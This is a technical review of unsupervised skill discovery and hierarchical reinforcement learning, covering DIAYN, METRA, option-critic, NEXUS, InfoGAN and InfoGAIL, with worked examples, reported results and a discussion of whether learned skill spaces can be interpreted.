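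On spring-wall, the full method learned faster at first, but the version without the inference network later reached a similar reward. The researchers infer that this task doesn't need varied skills. On L-wall, the full method did considerably better than all three alternatives by pushing the block along the edge of its container, which neither training task was meant to teach. Many solutions to the lifting task pressed the block against that edge to scoop it up, and the new network found a z that reused this movement. On rail-push, only the full method avoided hitting the table, which had been absent when the arm learned to lift.

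The results on the L-wall task are the best evidence that the inference network helps. When the researchers drew random values of z and plotted the block's path for each, the paths covered a much larger area with the inference network than without it. The extra variety seems to have come from solutions that the training tasks allowed but did not require.

The evidence is weaker for interpolation, the blending of two skills by choosing a z between them. Hausman and colleagues present spring-wall as a task that requires it. But the new network could change z as the observation changed, so it may have switched between skills instead of blending them. A more direct test would hold z fixed at several points between the two training tasks and compare the resulting movements.

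### DIAYN: skills without a task reward

All of this requires someone to write a reward for each training task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, removed that requirement. Their method, DIAYN, draws a skill z at random at the start of each run and keeps it to the end. A second network, the discriminator q(z|s), looks at each situation the agent reaches and estimates which skill is active. The agent's only reward for being in a situation s is

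r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the true skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25, or about 1.28.

| Probability given to the true skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 |
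| 1.00 | 1.39 |

The discriminator gets better at recognising the skills while the policy learns to reach situations that make them easier to recognise. Both networks are trained towards the same outcome, which Eysenbach and colleagues say avoids much of the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skill and situation. The argument is the one used for the action entropy, with the discriminator's estimate standing in for the true p(z|s). DIAYN also rewards random actions within each skill. Its full objective, before the discriminator replaces the true probabilities, is

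F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

H[Z] − H[Z|S] is the mutual information between skills and states, and H[A|S,Z] is the randomness of the actions within a skill. This randomness pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly close to the states another skill visits will often enter them and lose reward. It gets more reward by moving further away.

DIAYN draws skills from a fixed uniform distribution p(z). An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned p(z), so it drew its most distinctive skills more often, gave them more practice and soon used only a handful. DIAYN's discriminator sees situations but not actions. An observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move, so a difference in grip alone doesn't count as a different skill.

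Eysenbach and colleagues found that simulated robots learned skills nobody had specified. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On the mountain car task, DIAYN found several ways of reaching the flag without receiving the task's reward.

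The half-cheetah, ant and one-legged hopper learned faster when training started from the best available skill, though this comparison doesn't count the time spent discovering the skills. The researchers also used the discriminator to choose the skill most likely to have produced an expert's movements. The half-cheetah copied an expert standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to copy a handstand.

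### Why distinguishable skills may be trivial

Once the discriminator assigns 99% probability to the correct skill, the agent can gain only another 0.01 per step, however much more different the skills become (see the last rows of the reward table). *SCALAR* (2026) calls this weakness saturation and notes that it often leaves skills with only subtle differences.

Suppose a robot on a large grid has two skills. If one skill stays on one square and the other on the square next to it, the discriminator can always tell them apart, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 2. Skills that patrol opposite halves of the grid reach the same maximum. The size of the difference doesn't matter, as with mountain car runs that differ only in the third decimal of the velocity.

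Eysenbach and colleagues knew that distinguishable skills might not differ meaningfully, and they relied on random actions to spread the skills out. This helps on the grid, since an agent that moves at random can't stay on one square. It is less reliable for a robot with many joints, which may be able to move in many different ways without going anywhere. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) report in *METRA* that methods based on mutual information often settle on simple, static behaviours and fail to explore large parts of the space. DIAYN's curved walks are consistent with this finding, because a robot can walk in many distinct curves within a small area.

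People can also choose which differences between skills count in DIAYN. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so a new leg pose no longer counted as a new skill, and the skills became more useful for navigation. This works well when someone already knows what the skills should vary.

### METRA: rewarding distance

Park and colleagues replaced mutual information with a measure that includes distance. Mutual information compares how often skill and situation occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. It makes this comparison with the KL divergence, which takes no account of distance. METRA instead uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

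I_W(S; Z) = W( p(s, z), p(s) p(z) )

To optimise this, Park and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which they look for a score that is high for situations paired with the skill that produced them and low for random pairings. The score can't change faster than the distance between situations. They then simplify this form in three steps.

1. Let a network φ map each situation to a point in the skill space, and let the score be the product φ(s)·z.
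2. Score only the last situation of a run, s_T, and draw z from a distribution with an average of zero. The random pairings then contribute nothing, which leaves the average of φ(s_T)·z.
3. Subtract φ(s_0)·z for the first situation. This doesn't change the average, because z is drawn independently of where the run starts. The difference φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) is the sum of the changes at each step.

The result is a reward that the agent can receive at every step:

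r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for neighbouring situations

Suppose z is the direction (1, 0), and one step moves the robot's point in the skill space by (0.8, 0.6). The reward is 0.8. The same step earns 0.6 if z is (0, 1) and −0.8 if z is (−1, 0). A robot that moves around and returns to its starting point earns zero in total.

The restriction defines the distance between two situations as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. A total reward of 100 therefore requires the robot to reach a situation at least 100 steps away. This definition also works for camera images, where the difference in pixels between two pictures is a poor measure of how far the robot has travelled. The skill space has few dimensions, so φ has to use them for the changes that take longest to bring about. For a walking robot, these are usually changes in its location rather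 than in the pose of its legs.

Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods on five simulated environments. The ant and half-cheetah received numerical readings, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64 × 64-pixel images. METRA covered the most ground in most comparisons and was the only method that found varied ways for the quadruped and humanoid to move around. An earlier method that rewards straight-line distance worked on numerical readings but not on images. METRA's skills also gave the best or nearly the best results when an upper level reused them on five new tasks.

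φ can also be used to choose a skill for reaching a goal. If g is the goal situation, the z to use is the direction from φ(s) to φ(g). Choosing skills this way gave METRA the best results on all five goal-reaching tasks, without any training on them.

The tests favoured the method in some respects. The researchers coloured the floors so that the agent could work out its location from the image, and they measured success largely by the area covered, which is close to what METRA maximises. They also acknowledge that the objective is limited because it rewards only straight-line movement through the skill space and treats distance as equal in both directions. If a robot can fall off a ledge in 10 steps but needs 100 to climb back, φ can place the top and bottom of the ledge no more than 10 apart.

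### Was mutual information really the problem?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success doesn't depend on the Wasserstein distance. They noticed that METRA's training procedure enforces the limit on step length only on average. After 20 million steps with the ant, the average squared length was 0.9884, close to the predicted 1, but individual steps varied around it. They then proved that the training of φ approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information:

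bound = E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)]]

The first term of the bound rises when a step points in the direction of its own skill z, and the second falls when the step also matches randomly drawn skills z′. METRA trains φ on something close to the whole bound but rewards the policy with only the first term.

A skill space with only two directions, z = 1 and z = −1, shows the effect of dropping the other term. If the agent takes steps of length d in the direction of its skill, the whole bound is d − ln cosh d, where cosh d is the average of e^d and e^−d.

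| Step length d | Whole bound | Opening term alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 10 |

The full bound levels off at ln 2, which is also the maximum for two skills under DIAYN. The first term keeps growing, so the agent always gains by going further.

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the whole bound, keeps METRA's reward and drops the explicit limit on step length. On six tasks with ten repetitions each, CSF performed about as well as METRA, somewhat better on some tasks and worse on others. When they put the missing term back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. Changing the form of the score harmed CSF just as much.

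So the analysis supports using mutual information to learn φ, but not as the sole reward for the policy. METRA and CSF both depend on a reward that doesn't saturate. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their method scales to environments with many objects, chance events or partly hidden information.

### Changing the distance, and adding guidance

Later work keeps METRA's form but questions what should count as distance. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) sets out three methods as versions of one objective. LSD uses straight-line distance between situations, CSD uses a distance based on how hard a change is to bring about, and METRA uses time. The same paper describes a reward that also lets z control speed:

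r = 1 / (1 + σ ‖(φ(s′) − φ(s)) − z‖²)

The reward is highest when the step in the skill space equals z. Suppose z has length 0.5 and σ is 1. In the direction of z, a step of length 0.5 earns 1, and a step of length 1 earns 0.8. METRA's reward would be 0.25 for the short step and 0.5 for the long one, so its agent would go as fast as it could whatever the length of z.

The distance can also reflect human preferences. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) uses instruction videos to shape a distance function that favours desirable behaviour, and points out that this function need not obey the usual rules of distance, such as symmetry. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses large pretrained models for guidance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds symmetry into the Wasserstein objective, and *SCALAR* has a language model propose skills that suit the task. *COLLIE*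 (2026) describes prior knowledge as a way to reduce unnecessary exploration. Using such knowledge brings back some of the human input that DIAYN was designed to do without.

Neither distance nor mutual information has proved better for every kind of skill. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) tried to combine METRA with a set of reference motions and found that the reward collapsed to zero for repetitive ones. A repetitive motion returns to its starting pose, so if φ depends only on the body's pose, the changes in φ sum to zero over each cycle. The paper's method builds on DIAYN instead, despite DIAYN's known weakness. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) also keeps a DIAYN-style reward, but gives each part of the observation its own discriminator.

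METRA and CSF follow the usual order of training, discovering skills first and then learning to use them on a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) introduces Wayfarer, which does both at the same time. Wayfarer learns new skills from the experience its choices in the game produce, and those skills change the choices available to it.

### What the methods were built for

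Researchers designed these methods to help agents explore without a reward, reuse what they had learned and adapt quickly to new tasks, so they measured reward on a new task, area covered or time spent at a goal. The meaning of "skill space" also depends on the purpose. *Adversarial Skill Networks* (Mees, Merklinger and colleagues, 2019) learns a skill space from unlabelled videos, but doesn't use it to select behaviour. Distances in the space serve as the reward for a separate agent, which learns a new task from a single demonstration video. The researchers tested the space by matching frames from two views of the same task. On a colour-stacking task absent from training, the average mismatch was 0.099 of the video's length, compared with 0.112 for an earlier method and 0.081 when that method was trained on the task itself.

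*UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual information to language models to get more varied answers to the same problem, which raises the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. This doesn't require anyone to know what a given z means either.

None of these objectives rewards a skill for having a meaning that a person can name. They leave open which label goes with which skill, and METRA with a continuous z also leaves open how the axes of the skill space are oriented. Rotating z and φ by the same angle doesn't change any reward, so one training run could put "walk east" along the first axis while another could spread it across both axes.

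## What does splitting a policy into levels make visible?

In a hierarchical policy, an upper level chooses skills or goals and a lower level turns each choice into actions. An observer can then read the sequence of choices as well as the actions. How much the choices explain depends on whether each one lasts long enough to summarise several actions and whether a person can name it.

### Options and their log

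Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the standard definition of an option, which is what the upper level of a policy chooses, in 1999. An option has a set of situations where it may start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a stopping rule β(s), which gives the probability of stopping in situation s. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) restates this definition and describes the usual way to run options, in which the upper level picks an option, the option's policy acts until the option stops, and the upper level picks again.

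Two options are enough for the mountain car.

| Option | May start when | Action | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing right | velocity is zero or more | accelerate right | velocity drops below zero |
| Swing left | velocity is below zero | accelerate left | velocity is back to zero or more |

A car that starts at rest at −0.52 reaches the flag in about 120 steps this way. The log of its actions has about 120 entries, but the log of its options has three: swing right for about 39 steps, swing left for about 41, then swing right for about 39. A reader who wants to know why the car accelerates left at step 50 can see that this happens during the leftward swing, and can tell from the stopping rule when the swing will end. This account is coarse, since it leaves out why the policy needs the leftward swing. It is also easy to read because a person wrote and named both options.

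Bacon and colleagues developed option-critic, a method for agents to learn their own options. It trains each option's policy and stopping rule together with the upper level to raise the return, and the designer specifies only the number of options. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, they trained an agent with two options and found that one specialised in sequences with the "up" button and the other in sequences with "down". In a logged stretch of play, the submarine rises under one option and then dives under the other. Bacon and colleagues call this solution easy to interpret, although people named the options only after looking at the behaviour.

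### Why learned options collapse

Option-critic adjusts the stopping rule according to the advantage of the current option ω:

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

Q(s, ω) is the expected return from continuing with option ω, and V(s) is the expected return from choosing again. When the advantage, Q(s, ω) − V(s), is negative, training raises the probability of stopping. If the upper level always picks the best option, V(s) is the highest Q of any option, so the advantage can't be positive. For example, if the current option has a Q of −60 and the best one has a Q of −58, the advantage is −2 and stopping becomes more likely. If the current option is the best, the advantage is 0 and the probability of stopping doesn't change. Training can therefore raise this probability but never lower it. Because the estimates of Q fluctuate during training, almost any option will sometimes look slightly worse than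 another, and options may eventually last only one step.

Bacon and colleagues expected this, because single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task. In their Atari experiments, they added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option keeps running unless another is better by more than that. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a later remedy by Harb and colleagues, the deliberation cost, which also requires a new option to beat the current one by a margin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises another approach, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, in which the agent acts with long options and learns short ones from them.

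Options can also fail in the opposite way, when one option never stops and takes over the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes both failures and notes that either one turns the system back into ordinary reinforcement learning. For the mountain car, the log would have about 120 entries or just one, and neither would summarise anything. The remedies also make the log harder to interpret. A larger margin makes options last longer, so the length of an entry partly depends on a number the designer chose.

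### What extra options contribute

In a small maze of four connected rooms, option-critic agents reach the goal faster when they have more options. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested whether this is because options last for several steps. They forced every option to stop after one step and compared the expected number of steps to the goal, capping runs at 1,000 steps.

| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced stop at every step |
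|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The improvement was almost the same when no option lasted longer than a step. Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in how each option learns. Option-critic's original settings multiply an action's apparent advantage by 250 before converting it into a probability. If four actions start equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 for one of them becomes 2, which raises that action's probability to e² / (e² + 3), or about 0.71. An advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. The option then almost never takes the other actions, so it can't learn that one of them is better.

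Liu and Jing call an option necrotic on a square of the maze if it has settled on a wrong action there. In one version of the maze, a typical option was necrotic on about 59% of squares, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the options failed on different squares, so with eight options, the share of squares where every option was necrotic fell from 59% to 3.9%. When Liu and Jing made the agent try random actions during training, a single option's expected steps fell from 307 to 55 under the original reward, and all 350 training runs improved.

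If the options are partly broken versions of the same policy, a switch between them in the log may only mean that the agent has found one that works on that square, not that it has changed subgoal. The evidence comes from a small maze where the researchers could compute the correct actions, and the learned stopping rule had no consistent effect in versions with neural networks. It is still a good reason not to assume that options correspond to subtasks just because adding them improves performance.

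### Where the benefits of hierarchy come from

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested agents on tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through mazes and push blocks. Hierarchical agents could solve these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical agent, the upper level chose a target position every 10 steps and the lower level moved the joints to reach it.

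Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration. A popular alternative explanation is that target positions are more meaningful than joint movements and therefore easier to learn with, but they concluded that this made a negligible difference. To test it, they trained an ordinary single-level agent alongside the hierarchical one and took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. This "shadow" agent had to learn in terms of joint movements, but it no longer had to find good experience by itself. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other, as long as it learned from rewards summed over several steps.

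The researchers also built an agent with no upper level, the Switching Ensemble, which has five single-level policies. During training, it picks one at random to act for several steps at a time. It matched the hierarchical agent on all but one task, so a hierarchy's good performance is weak evidence that its choices mean anything. The target positions in these experiments were readable because the researchers had decided in advance that goals would be coordinates.

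Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to these designs and tasks. They did not test transfer to new tasks, where reusable skills might help more.

### Layers that act through a latent variable

Some designers make the lower level depend on the upper one by hiding part of the observation from it. Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, object that this can weaken the whole system. In their design, every layer sees the full observation and tries to solve the task itself. It maximises

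J = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α H[π(a|s)] ) ]

where α sets how much the entropy H is worth compared with reward. They build the hierarchy from the bottom up:

1. Train a layer that computes the action from the observation and a latent variable h. At every step, draw h from a fixed bell curve, called the prior.
2. Freeze this layer's weights and treat it as part of the environment.
3. Train a new layer that chooses h instead of the action. This layer has a latent variable of its own, drawn from its own prior.
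4. Repeat for as many layers as needed.

A layer's action is a = f(h; s), where f is invertible: in a given situation, each action comes from exactly one value of h. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of the action:

π(a|s) = p(h) · |det(∂f/∂h)|⁻¹

Here p(h) is the density of h under the prior, and the determinant measures how much f stretches a small region around h. If f stretches a region to twice its size, the same probability covers twice the space, so the density halves.

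Suppose the action is one number and, in some situation, f(h) = 0.5 + 0.2h. The value h = 0 has a density of about 0.40 and produces the action 0.5. The stretching factor is 0.2, so the density of that action is 0.40 / 0.2, or about 2. With f(h) = 0.5 + 0.4h, the density would be about 1 and the actions would spread twice as widely. The entropy bonus favours this wider spread, while the reward limits it to actions that work. Because the layer is invertible, different values of h must produce different actions, so no inference network is needed to ensure that h affects the action.

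Invertibility also means that the upper layer can produce any action, even if the lower layer learned something unhelpful. To produce the action 0.9, for example, it solves 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2h and outputs h = 2. By contrast, an upper level that chooses among six fixed skills can only use those six. However, the training objective penalises a layer for departing from its prior, which discourages some actions. The action −0.5, for instance, requires h = −5, which is far out on the bell curve.

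Haarnoja and colleagues first tested single layers on standard simulated robots, with five training runs per task, and found that they generally matched or beat earlier methods. On the two hardest tasks, the ant and a humanoid with 21 actuators, adding a second layer improved performance much further, especially when the first had trained for longer. They also trained a single policy, about the same size as the two layers together, all at once. It did about as well as the first layer alone on the ant and worse on the humanoid, so the gain came largely from training in stages rather than from the extra parameters.

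They then put the ant in a maze and trained the upper layer with a reward only for reaching the goal. The lower layer had already trained for 4 million steps in an open area, with a reward for speed in any direction, and the entropy bonus led it to walk in many directions. A policy trained from scratch on the goal reward failed. The layered policy ended up more than four times closer to the goal than the next best method, which fine-tuned the pretrained walker with a mixture of speed and goal rewards. Part of that gap arose because the speed reward pulled the other method away from the task.

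Like the objectives for learning z, this one does nothing to make the values of h nameable. The reward and the entropy depend only on how likely each action is, not on which h produces it. In the example above, f(h) = 0.5 − 0.2h gives the same action probabilities as f(h) = 0.5 + 0.2h, because the bell curve is symmetrical. A layer could use the plus sign in some situations and the minus sign in others without changing its score. The value h = 1 would then raise the action in one situation and lower it in another. Trained networks probably don't switch so erratically, but the objective doesn't reward keeping one meaning for h.

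Logging the latent variable h would not shorten the account of the behaviour, because h has as many numbers as the action and the upper layer chooses a new h at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the humanoid's upper layer outputs 21,000 latent numbers, as many as there are motor commands. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest letting layers work at different time scales as a future extension.

In *Learning transferable motor skills with hierarchical latent mixture policies*, Rao, Sadeghi and colleagues use a discrete latent variable to select a behaviour and a continuous one to vary how the robot carries it out. In robot manipulation tasks, their method sorted recorded data into distinct behaviours that the robot could perform. The discrete labels would be much easier to log than a list of continuous values, but someone would still have to work out what each label stands for.

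### An upper level written as rules

Designers can avoid this problem by deciding what the skills mean before training. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called NEXUS. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes a few skills, a reward for each, and rules for choosing between them. People then check and edit the result.

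NEXUS receives a list of objects and their attributes instead of pixels. In Seaquest, the list includes the positions of the submarine, sharks and divers, and the remaining oxygen. The rewards and rules refer to these objects. A separate neural network learns each skill from its own reward, and all the networks learn from the same experience. The "rescue" network can therefore learn from steps in which the "fight" network chose the actions.

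In the fully rule-based version, the upper level for Seaquest works as follows:

- If oxygen is low or the submarine is carrying all the divers it can, surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
- Otherwise, fight.

"Low" means less than 10 units of oxygen, and "close" means within 40 pixels. Suppose the submarine has 30 units of oxygen, two divers on board, an enemy 25 pixels away and another diver in view. A reader can see that the rules select "fight" because the enemy is close, and that they would select "rescue" if the enemy were 60 pixels away or "surface" if the submarine had 8 units of oxygen. NEXUS chooses a skill afresh at every step, so the same rules determine when each skill starts and stops, and there is no learned stopping rule that could collapse.

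Emunds and colleagues also tested a version with a neural upper level and a mixed version, in which the rules only determine which skills are allowed and a network picks the one with the highest expected return. This makes the choice harder to explain. In one scene, both fighting and rescuing were allowed, and the network chose to fight, which Emunds and colleagues say was "likely" because the diver was near the enemy. Over whole games of Seaquest, the network chose to surface on 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it. The rules do not explain why it chose something else on the other 30%.

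The NEXUS paper measures readability by comparing NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual actions. NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions and needs an average of 23.56 checks per decision. The NEXUS rules have four branches with four conditions and need an average of 3 checks. These averages treat every branch as equally likely, and they leave out the skills, which make the action choices that NUDGE's rules spell out. The comparison therefore shows that choosing skills takes fewer rules than choosing actions, but not that the whole NEXUS policy is simpler.

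### How well the rules work

According to the games' manuals, the player's goal is to rescue divers in Seaquest and to reach a baby at the top in Kangaroo, a game of climbing platforms. Agents can score points in both games while neglecting these goals, so Emunds and colleagues measured both the score and how well agents met the goals. In the table, PQN is the ordinary neural method that they built NEXUS on, and BlendRL is an earlier system that combines action rules with a neural policy.

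| System | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural upper level | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

(The figure above 100% presumably counts progress into the next level.)

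All three versions of NEXUS got further towards the stated goals than PQN. PQN still fell well short of NEXUS when Emunds and colleagues added the skill rewards to its own reward, so keeping the skills separate seems to help. BlendRL did better on everything except the Seaquest score, but people had to write detailed rules for its individual actions. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 for the mixed version's Seaquest score.

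The trained agents then played simplified games without enemies. In Seaquest, PQN and the version of NEXUS with a neural upper level scored 0, while the rules-only version scored 9,417 because its rules send the submarine to rescue divers when no enemy is nearby. In Kangaroo, however, the rules-only version's level completion fell from 84% to 52% in the simplified game.

NEXUS's rules explain the current skill but don't show which skills will follow. *SCALAR* also uses skills proposed by a language model, but a planner puts them in order before the agent carries them out. The plan therefore shows which skills the agent is due to use next, though the agent has less freedom to change course at each step.

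### What remains opaque inside each skill

Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why NEXUS selects a skill and what they trained the skill to achieve, but not how the skill achieves it. Once the rules select "fight", a neural network controls whether the submarine fires, turns or dodges. Someone who asks why the submarine turned left learns only that it was fighting.

Even that answer depends on whether the skill's name fits. For the skill called "fight", the language model had proposed a reward for reducing the number of enemies, but the researchers replaced it with +1 for an increase in the score and −1 for losing a life. In Seaquest, surfacing with a full load of divers also raises the score, so "fight" could learn some of the behaviour that belongs to "surface". Emunds and colleagues show that NEXUS earns most of the skill rewards reliably, which is good evidence that the skills learn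 the behaviour their rewards encourage, but weaker evidence that each skill does only what it is named for. Running one skill alone and recording what it does would be a more direct test.

The researchers also reduced Seaquest's four proposed skills to three, set the thresholds and reordered the rules. For Crafter, a survival game, they wrote the skill rewards themselves. This manual work is a large part of why the upper level is readable.

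The rules also depend on an accurate list of objects, which Emunds and colleagues assumed in their main experiments. When they made the list omit objects 10% of the time and added small errors to the rest, every method's performance in Seaquest dropped significantly, although training NEXUS with the same errors prevented most of its drop. In Kangaroo, performance unexpectedly rose.

The rules in NEXUS explain only part of the agent's behavior. If someone raises the oxygen threshold from 10 to 20, a reader can predict that the agent will select "surface" earlier. The rules don't help the reader predict whether the submarine will get past a shark on the way up, because that depends on the neural network. Emunds and colleagues leave testing how well people understand NEXUS agents to a future user study.

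## Can people read a learned skill space?

The skills in NEXUS have names because people and a language model chose them before training. When an agent learns z from experience instead, someone has to work out what each value means. The hope that this would be easy comes from research on generated images. If training rewards a network for keeping z recoverable from its output, each part of z might come to correspond to one feature that people recognise.

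### Codes for digits and for overtaking

In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) modified a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator is trained to tell these images from real ones. This training doesn't determine how the generator uses its random numbers, and Chen and colleagues point out that a perfect generator can have an arbitrarily bad internal representation. They therefore reserved a few of the numbers as a code c and rewarded the generator when another network could work out c from the image. The reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between c and the image, much like DIAYN's reward.

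For images of handwritten digits, the researchers gave the code one part with ten possible values and two parts that ranged from −1 to 1. The bound quickly reached 2.30, which is ln 10, the maximum for ten equally likely values. Each of the ten values mostly produced one digit. After they matched each value to a digit, the code classified digits with 5% error. One of the other two parts rotated the digit, and the other changed its width. On images of faces, separate parts controlled pose, elevation and lighting.

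Mutual information alone can't explain why the ten values stood for digits, because ten clearly different stroke thicknesses would also have given mutual information of 2.30. Chen and colleagues chose as many values as there are digits, which probably helped.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, applied the same idea to policies that imitate people. Human demonstrations often mix several habits, and an ordinary imitator may learn a poor compromise between them. InfoGAIL's policy π(a|s,c) also receives a code c, which stays fixed for a whole run. Its objective is

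min over π and Q, max over D:  E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁ L(π,Q) − λ₂ H(π)

D estimates whether a situation and action came from the policy or from a human expert. The policy is trained to make its behavior indistinguishable from the expert's. Q estimates the code from the situation and action, L is the resulting lower bound on mutual information, and H measures how random the actions are.

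Li and colleagues tested this in the racing simulator TORCS, with camera images as input. In their unlabelled demonstrations, human drivers cornered in either the inside or the outside lane and overtook on either the left or the right. With a two-valued code, the policy learned to take the inside lane for one value and the outside lane for the other. The code also determined the side on which it overtook. An imitation policy without a code overtook on the right and then swerved left once it was past the other car, apparently because some demonstrations passed on the left.

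The researchers also used Q to sort frames from the human demonstrations. It separated almost all the turning frames correctly. On overtaking, it got 81.9% right, compared with 50% for guessing, 61.7% for the better of two simple methods that also needed no labels, and 90.8% for a standard image classifier.

These codes had two values for data that showed two habits, and people found out only afterwards which value matched which habit. With so few values, that is a minor inconvenience, because someone can watch a run for each value and name it. A continuous skill space is harder to label, because each axis needs a meaning that holds along its whole length.

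### Why training can't fix the axes

Suppose z consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density is

p(z) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance of z from the centre, so the distribution is round. Now suppose a walking robot's policy π has learned to use z₁ for speed and z₂ for turning. A second policy first rotates z by 45 degrees and then does what the original would do:

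π′(a|s,z) = π(a|s,Rz), where Rz = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

| z | Original policy: speed, turning | Rotated policy: speed, turning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Rotating z doesn't change its density, so both policies produce the same mix of behaviour, with the same rewards and randomness. The inference network can reverse the rotation and recover z just as well, so every term in the objective has the same value for both policies. The rotated policy doesn't need a larger network either, because the first layer's weights on z can absorb the rotation. The same holds for any angle. But a person can easily read the original policy's axes, while changing z₁ in the rotated policy alters both speed and turning.

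Drawing z from a distribution that isn't round, such as a uniform distribution over a square, doesn't solve the problem, even though a rotated square no longer covers the same region. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that for any z with two or more independent dimensions and a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible functions f that leave its distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every input.

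For the square, one can build such a function in three steps:

1. Replace each number with the bell-curve value at the same percentile.
2. Rotate the result by 45 degrees.
3. Convert each number back to a percentile.

The centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), does not move. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) on the bell curves, then (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.76) back in the square. Changing only the first number therefore changes both outputs.

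Locatello and colleagues studied models that learn the causes of variation in a set of images. Such a model is trained only on the images, and z and f(z), where f is a reversible function, can produce exactly the same ones. A representation that matches z perfectly is then entangled with respect to f(z), and it is impossible to tell from the images which of the two is the true cause. The same argument applies to skills if f is placed in front of the policy, because a reversible function doesn't change mutual information.

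In practice, some versions of the code may be easier to learn than others. InfoGAN, for instance, estimates the continuous parts of the code as independent bell curves, which may fit a warped code poorly. This could partly explain why rotation and width ended up on separate axes, but a designer cannot rely on it.

### What 12,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often unsupervised methods succeed anyway. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of each method's penalty, seven sets of images and 50 random starting points. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, meaning that each dimension tracks only one factor.

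On average, the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, which often let a run with poor settings beat one with good settings.

Without knowing the true factors, researchers have no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs. The measures of disentanglement require those factors, and the quantities that don't require them showed no clear relation to the scores. Choosing settings that had done well on another set of images hardly helped. They matched or beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement also changed.

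The experiments used still images, so the percentages don't apply directly to policies. But they suggest that a readable skill space from a single training run is weak evidence for a method, because the next run might mix the same factors. The designer would have to inspect the behaviour to find out.

### What escapes the theorem

According to the theorem, unsupervised disentanglement is impossible for arbitrary models and data, so a method needs suitable assumptions about both. Locatello and colleagues recommend drawing extra information from interaction with the environment, weak labels and the order of events in time. Skill learning already provides interaction and temporal order.

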